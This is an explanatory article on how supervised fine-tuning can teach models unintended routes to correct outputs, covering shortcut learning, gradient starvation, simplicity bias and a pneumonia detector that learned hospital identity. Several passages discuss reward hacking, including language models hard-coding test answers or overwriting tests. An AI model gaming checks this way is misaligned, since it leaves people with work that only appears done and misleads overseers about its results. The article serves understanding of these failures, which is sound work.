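# Specification gaming under supervised fine-tuning: how training on desired outputs can teach a different route to them

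## What supervised fine-tuning asks of a model and what it leaves open

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a trained machine learning model to a task using examples. Each example pairs an input with the output the trainer wants, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until those outputs become likely. Developers use SFT to turn large language models that only continue text into ones that answer questions, and to adapt image classifiers to new categories.

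Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to output but not how to arrive at it, so the model can learn to reproduce every example by a computation the trainer never had in mind. Such a model passes every check that resembles its training data but fails when circumstances change. Some researchers call this specification gaming, a term that developed around a different kind of training, and others think it fits supervised fine-tuning badly.

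### The loss

An example consists of an input $x$ and a target $y$, the output that the example tells the model to produce. For a language model, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response, which the model handles as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model produces one token at a time, so the probability it gives to the whole response is a product, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out in a short derivation:

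$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the target's tokens before it. The loss, which is the number that training lowers, is minus the logarithm of this product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training averages $L$ over the dataset. Suppose a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02, most of it from the middle token. Raising that token's probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.43. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every target token a probability of 1.

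A classifier is the case where $T = 1$. Its target is a single label from a fixed list, and its loss on an example is $-\log p(\text{label} \mid x)$. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives a form that covers both cases. At each position, the target amounts to a distribution with all its probability on the observed token, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that distribution and the model's own. The loss therefore penalizes probability on a good synonym as much as probability on nonsense.

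Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the earlier and far larger stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. SFT differs in its data and in its use of masking, which leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses but not to predict users' questions. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in text. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris.

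The loss formula contains only the probabilities of outputs. It has no term for the features of the prompt that the model relied on, or for the steps between prompt and output. This remains true when the target includes a reasoning trace, meaning written working that comes before the final answer, because the loss scores the trace token by token like the rest of the output.

### Outputs and routes

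A model's route is the computation that takes it from an input to its output, and the intended route is the one the trainer hopes the examples will teach. Two routes that give the same probabilities on every training input have the same loss by definition, no matter how many examples there are or how carefully someone has checked them.

A model can learn to produce the outputs of a behaviour without learning the behaviour itself. Someone who has memorised the answers to fifty multiplication problems can do as well on a test of those problems as someone who has learned to multiply, but only the second person can multiply numbers they have never seen before.

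Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training selects one function from a large family, indexed by parameters $\theta$, according to how well each performs on the training data. Problems can arise when two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both perform well on that data but behave differently on later data. Which one training finds then depends on the model's inductive biases, which are its built-in leanings towards some functions over others, and on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters. Those biases can be strong, which is why models so often learn what their trainers wanted, but they don't come from the targets.

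Some differences in route never matter. For example, two programs can sort lists by different methods and return the same result for every possible list. A difference matters when two routes give the same outputs on the training inputs but different outputs on inputs the model will receive in use.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the ambiguity with a toy dataset in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network, with three fully connected layers, to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger, so their pictures contained more white pixels. Most people would sort these pictures by shape, but sorting them by the number of white pixels or the object's position works just as well.

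The network did very well on new pictures drawn in the same way (an in-distribution test). Geirhos and colleagues then gave it an out-of-distribution test, one whose examples differ systematically from the training examples, using pictures in which position no longer went with category. Its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing because it had been classifying the pictures by position.

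A simplified count gives an idea of how much the training pictures left open. Treat each cue as having two values: the shape is a star or a moon, the size is large or small, and the position is on one diagonal or the other. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of picture. A rule assigns one of two labels to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Training shows two kinds only, large stars on their diagonal and small moons on theirs, and therefore fixes two of the eight labels. The other six can go either way, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit the training data perfectly. Three of the 64 rely on a single cue:

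| Kind of picture | Seen in training | Label by shape | Label by size | Label by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large star, stars' diagonal | yes | star | star | star |
| Small moon, moons' diagonal | yes | moon | moon | moon |
| Large star, moons' diagonal | no | star | star | moon |
| Small star, stars' diagonal | no | star | moon | star |

The remaining 61 combine cues or follow no pattern that a person would think of. One takes a majority vote of the three cues. Another answers "star" unless the object is both small and on the moons' diagonal.

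Even a million more pictures of the same kind, with large stars and small moons in their usual places, would not rule out any of the 64 rules, whereas a single labelled picture of a new kind would rule out half of them. Even a well-chosen test may not narrow the choice to one rule. Moving the objects without changing their sizes adds two new kinds of picture and cuts the 64 rules to 16, which still include both the rule based on shape and the rule based on size. The number of rules that fit also grows very quickly with the number of cues. If $n$ two-valued cues all coincide in training, $2^{2^n-2}$ rules fit, which is more than a billion for five cues.

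The count is crude. It overstates how much is left open because it treats all the rules as equal candidates, when training reaches some of them far more readily than others. It also leaves out some possibilities, because each rule is only a table of inputs and outputs, and several routes may compute the same table.

Geirhos and colleagues write that a network could not infer the difference between the intended solution and the shortcut from this training data. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have used the position shortcut. In this case, the designer's choice of architecture can rule out a shortcut that the examples leave open.

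### Four levels of decision rule

From this example Geirhos and colleagues build a taxonomy. It consists of four sets of decision rules, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, including those that fail on the training data itself. Answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel is one of these, since the moons are white too.
2. Rules that get the training examples right. Some of them fail on new examples from the same source, and this is the familiar problem of overfitting.
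3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. Shortcuts belong here.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working in out-of-distribution tests where shortcuts fail.

The simplified count has 256 possible rules, of which 64 fit the training data and one is intended. A rule stated in terms of shape, size and position cannot overfit by memorising individual pictures, so the same 64 rules pass the in-distribution test.

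A shortcut is an unintended route that works on data like the training data but fails when a coincidence in that data no longer holds. Machine learning researchers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the other. This procedure is good at detecting overfitting, but it cannot detect shortcuts because shuffling ensures that both parts contain the same coincidences.

The data also doesn't show which solution is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If the trainer had wanted the model to detect position, and had used stars and moons only as objects to place in the corners, shape would have been the shortcut, even with the same pictures and labels. They conclude more generally that data alone rarely constrains a model enough, and that making a dataset larger does not by itself solve the problem.

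### Four overlapping names

People who study classifiers call this "shortcut learning." AI safety researchers use three other terms, and what each one covers has changed over the years.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Nearly all its cases come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score from a reward function. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead. The post opens with an analogy much closer to SFT, in which a student rewarded for correct homework copies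 another student's answers and learns none of the material.

In the strict sense, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance according to the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) was the first paper to formalise this definition, and it calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Everyday usage has since become looser. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that the phrase sometimes means only exploiting rewards during RL and sometimes means exploiting any evaluation, even after training has ended. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, proposes "misspecified-reward exploitation" for what happens in training and "task gaming" for cheating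 on a task that the prompt describes, for instance by overwriting the tests that a program has to pass. In the looser sense, a reward hack is any solution that satisfies the check without doing the task, and a language model can learn to write one from examples with no reward involved.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal even though the feedback it received in training was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a standard example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Shah and colleagues, whose definition does not depend on RL, add that the model must remain competent in the new situation but use that competence for the wrong purpose. This excludes failures to generalise in which the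 model simply breaks down.

In one of their cases, which involves no reward, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, a computer asks the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3. Gopher asked the right questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The samples fitted the rules "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering" equally well. This was not fine-tuning, because Gopher's parameters did not change, but the ambiguity is the same as in the stars and moons example.

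Google DeepMind's later safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by what is wrong with the specification. Specification gaming results from an incorrect specification, where the reward function or the training data encourages something the designers do not want. Goal misgeneralisation results from an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. Under this distinction, the network that sorted stars by position is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because its labels were right but its training data had too few kinds of picture.

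Earlier usage was less consistent. Victoria Krakovna's original 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, was meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Yet it included two classifiers, highlighted in Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018), that could have learned their behaviour from correctly labelled data. One was supposed to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms but had learned the alternating order in which the two types were presented. The other rated skin lesions as more likely to be cancerous if there was a ruler in the photograph.

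### Does "gaming" fit?

One objection to using the word "gaming" for SFT is that there seems to be no reward to game. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT as imitation of expert demonstrations without an explicit reward signal, whereas RL updates a model on the basis of its own attempts. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes in a footnote that one could assign an implicit reward to any training process, including SFT, and count every undesired behaviour as exploiting it, but calls this unnatural and "unhelpfully broad". A second objection is that the targets may all be correct. Gaming suggests a gap between what the rules reward and what their author wanted, and a dataset in which every star is labelled "star" does not seem to have one. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, even list learning from demonstrations among the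 ways to get around specification problems, since the designer doesn't have to write down an objective.

On the other side, the implicit reward is more than a manner of speaking. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it in a few lines. Write $y^*$ for the target. The SFT update follows the gradient of $\log p(y^* \mid x)$, and that gradient equals an average over responses $y$ that the model itself might produce:

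$$\nabla \log p(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The equality holds because every response other than $y^*$ contributes zero, and the factor $1/p$ cancels the probability of drawing $y^*$. Apart from the extra weight $1/p$, the right-hand side has the form of an RL update in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the target exactly and 0 for anything else. Wu and colleagues offer this only as a theoretical interpretation, and the weight does make the update differ from ordinary RL (they blame it for much of SFT's poor generalisation). But the reward in the formula depends only on $x$ and $y$, so a response that matches the target gets the same reward whatever computation produced it.

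Specification gaming does not require the pursuit of reward, so the objection that SFT involves no such pursuit fails. Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that the well-known recent cases in RL do not involve it either. Models that hard-code the answers to tests have found unintended solutions to tasks, which does not show that they care about the reward signal. He adds that different motivations can produce identical behaviour and that nobody has a reliable way of telling them apart. If "gaming" required a motive, most of the accepted examples would be in doubt, so the word has to describe a relation between a specification, a behaviour and an intention, all of which are present in SFT.

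SFT's specification is the dataset and the loss together, because training receives no other information about the task. Rudner and Toner have hopes for demonstrations, but their image classification example shows why even a dataset without errors is a proxy. The stated objective is to find a model that misclassifies as few as possible of a given set of training images, and it stands in for finding one that classifies any image correctly. A shortcut satisfies the stated objective but not the intended one. Recent papers often describe training labels, as well as rewards, as something a model can game. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* opens with the difficulty of specifying correct labels and rewards, and refers to models that "game" training signals in general.

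The objection about correct targets still holds, and it affects how a trainer fixes the problem. The trainer can correct wrong targets, but when the targets are right and too many routes fit them, the trainer has to add examples that separate the routes or change how training chooses among them. Using "specification gaming" broadly does no harm as long as it doesn't hide that difference and nobody takes it to mean that the model was trying to cheat.

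### Where an unintended route can enter

The stars and moons example shows most clearly what supervised fine-tuning leaves open. All the targets are correct, but a model can learn to produce them in several ways because different cues occur together in the data.

A model can also learn to reproduce the process of the person who wrote the demonstrations or labelled the correct answers, including that person's habits and mistakes, instead of learning the task. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. The company trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool followed Amazon's past hiring decisions, which were not an accurate measure of merit. Wherever a labeller errs in a predictable way, a model that predicts the labeller's answers will have a lower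 loss than a model that gives the correct ones.

A target can also teach more than the trainer intended. When a demonstrator looks up a fact and states it confidently, a model that lacks the fact gets an example of asserting something it does not know. A correct program may come with a reasoning trace that dwells on how to satisfy the tests, and training makes both the trace and the program more likely. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that a model can learn to game tasks even when the outcome labels are perfect. And if a model already represents an answer as false, training it to give that answer can teach it something about when to say false things.

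## Why training settles on one route among those that fit

The network that sorted stars and moons by position would have had the same loss if it had sorted them by shape, so the loss cannot explain why it learned position. The explanation is in how training reaches a solution. Gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all neural network training, starts from some setting of the parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It does not compare finished rules, so a rule it can reach in fewer steps has an advantage over an equally accurate rule that takes more. A model with only two parameters is enough to show this.

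### Two cues and two weights

Suppose the label $y$ is either +1 or −1 and the input consists of two cues, both always right. The strong cue has the value $x_1 = 3y$ and the weak cue has the value $x_2 = y$. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with the loss described above, computes an output $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of $f$. Its loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = yf$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. On every training example,

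$$m = 3w_1 + w_2.$$

All pairs of weights with the same $m$ therefore tie. A margin of 10 can come from the weights (10/3, 0), which use only the strong cue, from (0, 10), which use only the weak one, or from any weighted average of the two.

Each step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights as follows:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + 3\eta e, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \eta e, \qquad e = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

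The error signal $e$ on the left of the last equation is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label (the $e$ on the right is Euler's number). At each step, the strong cue's weight moves three times as far as the other weight because the strong cue's values are three times as large. If both weights start at zero, they are $3k$ and $k$ after any number of steps, where $k$ is the running total of $\eta e$. The margin is $9k + k = 10k$, and nine tenths of it comes from the strong cue.

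Now reverse the strong cue at test time, so that $x_1 = -3y$, and leave the weak cue alone. The output becomes

$$f = 3k(-3y) + ky = -8ky,$$

which has the wrong sign on every example. More training increases $k$ and makes the model more confident in its wrong answers. Reversing the weak cue instead gives $8ky$ and no errors at all. The model has learned something about the weak cue, but the strong one outvotes it whenever they disagree.

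Cue strength is only half of the story, because the starting point matters too. Start a second model from the weights (−1, 3). Its margin is also zero, and since each update depends only on the margin, the two models give identical outputs on the training data at every step from then on. With the strong cue reversed, however, the second model outputs $(6 - 8k)y$. At $k = 0.5$, when both models give the right training label a probability of 99.3%, the first gets every reversed example wrong and the second gets every one right. Their loss curves are the same throughout. (The second model's advantage wears off once $k$ passes 0.75.)

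### How an easy cue starves the others

The same equations also show that the error signal shrinks as the margin grows, whichever cue produced the margin. Once the strong cue has made the model confident, little error remains from which to learn the weak one. With very small steps, a model that has both cues reaches a weight of 0.5 on the weak cue by the time its margin is 5. That is roughly a fifth of the weight of about 2.6 that a model with only the weak cue reaches in the same amount of training.

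*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a theorem. They write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the strengths of two features in the training data and $z_2^*$ for how much the fully trained network responds to the second. If the first feature is the stronger and the examples mix the two, then

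$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0,$$

so strengthening the first feature leaves the network responding less to the second, even though the second is as informative as before. The proof covers two classes, two weakly coupled features and networks so wide that their output changes almost linearly with their parameters.

In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them with a small gap, and this small change was enough to make the network use the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary. Starvation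 does harm when the trainer wanted the network to use a feature it ignores, but Pezeshki and colleagues add that it can help when the dominant feature is also reliable in use, because ignoring the rest protects the network from overfitting.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-weight model, the weak cue gets a small share. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases where the share is practically nothing. They built datasets in which several cues each determine the label perfectly but differ in simplicity, which they define as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of a cue. With a simple cue, one threshold separates the positive examples from the negative ones. With a complex cue, the classes lie in five or seven alternating bands, so a network has to learn several thresholds.

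One dataset had a single simple cue and 49 complex, five-band cues. To find out which cues a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values across examples, which destroys its connection with the label, and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. Shuffling the simple cue lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex cues at once left it at 1.0. A much wider network behaved the same way with 249 complex cues. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were learnable.

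Image classifiers did the same on another dataset, in which each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared above cars, and ones above trucks. Four standard image networks classified by the digit and were unaffected when the photographs changed, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Starvation helps explain such an extreme result. No single threshold on a banded cue separates the classes, so a small change in the weight on that cue barely lowers the loss early in training. The simple cue removes most of the error before the network can build the several thresholds it needs to use the banded one. For a network with one hidden layer and a three-band cue, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights on the banded cue barely move from their starting values.

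They also made the simple cue less accurate than its competitors, so that it was right 95% of the time while every seven-band cue was always right. Six networks of different sizes still relied on the simple cue alone, and their test accuracy was 94% to 95%, although any seven-band cue would have given 100%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised many of the examples the simple cue got wrong instead of learning the complex cues.

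### Predictive cues and available cues

Counting straight pieces works for artificial data but is hard to apply to the background of a photograph. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use a broader distinction. A cue's predictivity is the proportion of training examples on which it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They point out that the "strength" in the gradient starvation theorem mixes the two, and designed their experiments to vary each separately.

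Each artificial example encoded two numbers, a core cue and a shortcut cue, in an input with 100 dimensions. The core cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue matched it at most that often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, or made the core cue less available by passing it through extra random layers. A model should rely on the shortcut to some extent because it carries information about the label, so they compared each model with the statistically optimal classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias.

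When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that cue was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where availability depended only on size. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

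Linear models had almost no such bias, unlike the model in the two-weight example, because the data differ. In the example the cues never disagree, so the loss does not favour either cue, and their sizes determine which one the model relies on. In Hermann and colleagues' data the cues are noisy and disagree on some training examples, so the loss favours one weighting, and a linear model can reach it whatever the sizes of the cues. A nonlinear network departs from that weighting. Their theory predicts that a very wide network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. By their formula, the network becomes more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the less predictive cue's amplification is about 1.24 times as great. The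 theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative.

They found the same pattern in more natural pictures. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour made the classifiers better at recognising birds in the wrong habitat. Outside a designed experiment, though, availability and predictivity are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimated availability from the early phase of training and found that it rose as the shortcut became more predictive.

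### What pretraining changes

All these networks except a few of the image classifiers started from random parameters. SFT starts from a pretrained model, and the two-weight example shows two ways this can matter. Pretraining can change the size of the cues, by representing some of them more prominently inside the model, and it can change the starting weights. Either change can make the intended cue the easy one.

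Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this by fine-tuning language models, including BERT and T5, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They gave the models two cues. In one dataset, the intended cue was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both cues. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the shortcut in place, so the changed sentence is a counterexample to the shortcut.

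Lovering and colleagues first measured how extractable each cue was. They trained a classifier to detect the cue from the pretrained model's representation and counted the bits needed to transmit the cue's values with that classifier's help. A cue that the classifier learns to detect quickly takes few bits. They then varied the proportion of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data from none to half and recorded the lowest proportion at which the model classified almost perfectly. Across 20 pairs of cues, the more extractable the intended cue was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5.

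In some pairs, the intended cue was easier to extract than the shortcut, and the models learned it even from data in which the shortcut always worked. This encouraging result helps explain why fine-tuning so often succeeds on data that fits more than one route. When the intended cue was much harder to extract, fine-tuning could leave it unused, even though the models were able to learn it in isolation. The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, because no experiment changed a cue's extractability and measured the effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the test to RL and also found a preference for more extractable features, so the preference does not seem specific to training on fixed targets.

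### More data and more counterexamples

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) study when a model leaves an easy cue for a harder one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, they treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a rule and corrections for the examples where the rule fails. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time and a complex rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to write down. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right on every training example, it needs no corrections, and the complex rule gives a longer description however much data there is.

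Kasetty and colleagues report that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from feature to feature in the order this theory predicts. They also find conditions in which less data is better, because it keeps a network from learning a complex but unreliable cue. Shah and colleagues' result with the 95% cue is harder to explain with the theory. Their networks had enough examples to learn the perfect cues but did not switch to them, so either the data fell short of the break-even point or gradient descent compresses less well than the theory assumes.

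Starvation also looks different when the data contains exceptions to the shortcut. Examples that the shortcut gets right soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the exceptions make up most of what is left. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch. Each input was five whole numbers between 0 and 19. The label was whether their sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as a success if at any point it got all 2,048 examples right on a test where the shortcut was always wrong.

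| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 90%, the exceptions produced gradients roughly 9 to 17 times as large as those from other examples. The larger model usually went on to learn the true rule, while the smaller one kept using the shortcut throughout training. Chou and Hoang take this as a warning against balancing datasets. At 50%, however, the shortcut predicts nothing, so the larger model's failure there has more to do with the difficulty of the true rule than with the shortcut. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs at the 90% setting learned the true rule, but 15 of those later lost it.

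There is less evidence from full-sized language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to their training by running a small model briefly, sorting examples by how fast their loss falls, and repeating or rephrasing the slow ones. Its premise is that an early low loss means the model has learned the easiest feature, such as a familiar phrase or a sentence template. That is plausible, but the easiest feature can also be the intended one, as it sometimes was for BERT and T5, and the loss can't be used to tell which it is.

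### The model's own text and other people's

The argument so far does not depend on where the targets came from. Their source might matter for language models, because developers often fine-tune a model on its own responses, keeping only those that a filter approves. One appealing idea is that this strengthens whatever computation produced the good responses, while training on another author's responses only teaches the model to imitate them.

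The claim that the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer affects how it behaves later follows almost directly from the loss, which scores the reasoning trace along with the answer. The loss gives no direct support to the separate claim that the computation that led the model to write that reasoning also affects later behavior. For a given model, prompt and response, the gradient is the same whoever wrote the response and however they arrived at it.

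The two-weight model counts against the second claim. With weights of (0, 2), the model relies on the weak cue alone. When it is trained on a correct label that it produced itself, the strong cue's weight still rises three times as fast as the weak cue's, although the strong cue played no part in producing that label.

Networks with more than one layer behave differently. Suppose each cue has two weights in a row, $u$ and $v$, so that it contributes $uvx$ to the output. One small step then changes the product $uv$ by about $\eta e\,(u^2 + v^2)$ times the size of the cue. If both weights are 0.1 for the strong cue (size 3) and 1 for the weak cue (size 1), the strong cue's product grows at a rate proportional to 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, and the weak cue's at a rate proportional to 1 × 2 = 2, over thirty times as fast. A pathway that already carries a signal to the output receives more of the gradient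 than one that is nearly disconnected. When a model trains on its own text, the pathway that produced the text is already connected, so the update tends to strengthen it, though another connected pathway may raise the probability of the same tokens with a smaller change to the weights.

When a model is trained on another author's text, it may have no existing pathway that matches how the author chose the tokens. Training then strengthens whatever in the model already makes those tokens somewhat more likely, which may be a surface pattern unrelated to the author's reasons for choosing them.

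Selection matters as well. Averaged over everything a model might write in response to a prompt, the gradient of the log-probability is exactly zero:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = 0.$$

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples does not, on average, move it in any particular direction. Filtering the samples gives the training a direction, as does using a different prompt in training from the one that produced them. Training then strengthens whatever the retained samples contain more of than the model's usual output, which can include habits the filter was never meant to select.

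### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Another argument for using the model's own text is that demonstrations can contain errors. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an expert who would always act well, except that each step has probability $\eta$ of coming from a source of noise instead (this $\eta$ is unrelated to the step size above). The student sees only the noisy steps and has to match the noise-free expert. In SFT, the student learns from complete noisy demonstrations, while in on-policy distillation it writes the text itself and the teacher supplies a target for each next token.

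When the expert is clean and the student can represent it, SFT is optimal, and the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend explicitly on their length. When a fraction $\eta$ of the expert's steps are noisy, the number needed can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ for demonstrations of $H$ steps. If 20% of steps are noisy and a demonstration has 31 steps, only about one demonstration in a thousand is free of noise, and after an early slip the rest of a demonstration may cover situations the clean expert would never have reached. When the student writes the text and the noisy teacher advises on it, the data requirement grows only with the square of the length, because the advice always applies to a situation the student is actually in and the errors do not accumulate.

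Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training a student to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with written intermediate steps. The student learned fastest with SFT when the teacher was clean. When the teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and produced only noise after its first error, the student learned nothing from SFT in over a million interactions. Standard on-policy distillation also failed. Only the variant suggested by the theory reached perfect accuracy. It differs mainly in that the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling.

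A test on school mathematics problems fit the theory less well. A student model with 270 million parameters learned from a related teacher with a billion. The distillation methods beat SFT even with the cleaner teacher, which the theory does not predict. However, the theory assumes that the student can represent the expert exactly, and a smaller model may be unable to. When the teacher's sampling was so random that its accuracy fell to zero, only one version of the new method produced a student that scored above zero.

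These experiments use targets from the teacher, so they do not show that a model strengthens its own reasoning by training on its own answers. The theory also measures success by how closely the student's behaviour matches the clean expert's, not by how the student produces it. On-policy text can still narrow the choice of route, for the same reason that a new kind of picture does in the stars and moons example. Two routes that give the same output on everything a demonstrator writes may give different outputs after one of the student's own mistakes, and a target placed there can fit one route but not the other.

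## Classifiers trained on correct labels

In the following cases, the training labels are correct or nearly correct, but the classifier still learns something other than the task. These are ordinary cases of fine-tuning. The X-ray classifiers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and most of the text classifiers started from pretrained language models such as BERT.

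### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They fine-tuned a pneumonia detector on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana X-rays for an out-of-distribution test. They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

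On new films from the two training hospitals, the detector's AUC was 0.931. On the Indiana films it was 0.815.

At Mount Sinai, one of the two training hospitals, 34.2% of the films were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, the other. A rule that ignored the film and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The AUC is calculated from pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of these pairs, the film with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. Pairs from a single hospital are ties, which count as half.

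When Zech and colleagues tested the same detector on one hospital at a time, where identifying the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Detectors trained on a single hospital's films scored about the same there (0.802 and 0.750). Combining the data had therefore hardly changed how well the network classified films from either hospital, and most of the apparent improvement came from telling the hospitals apart.

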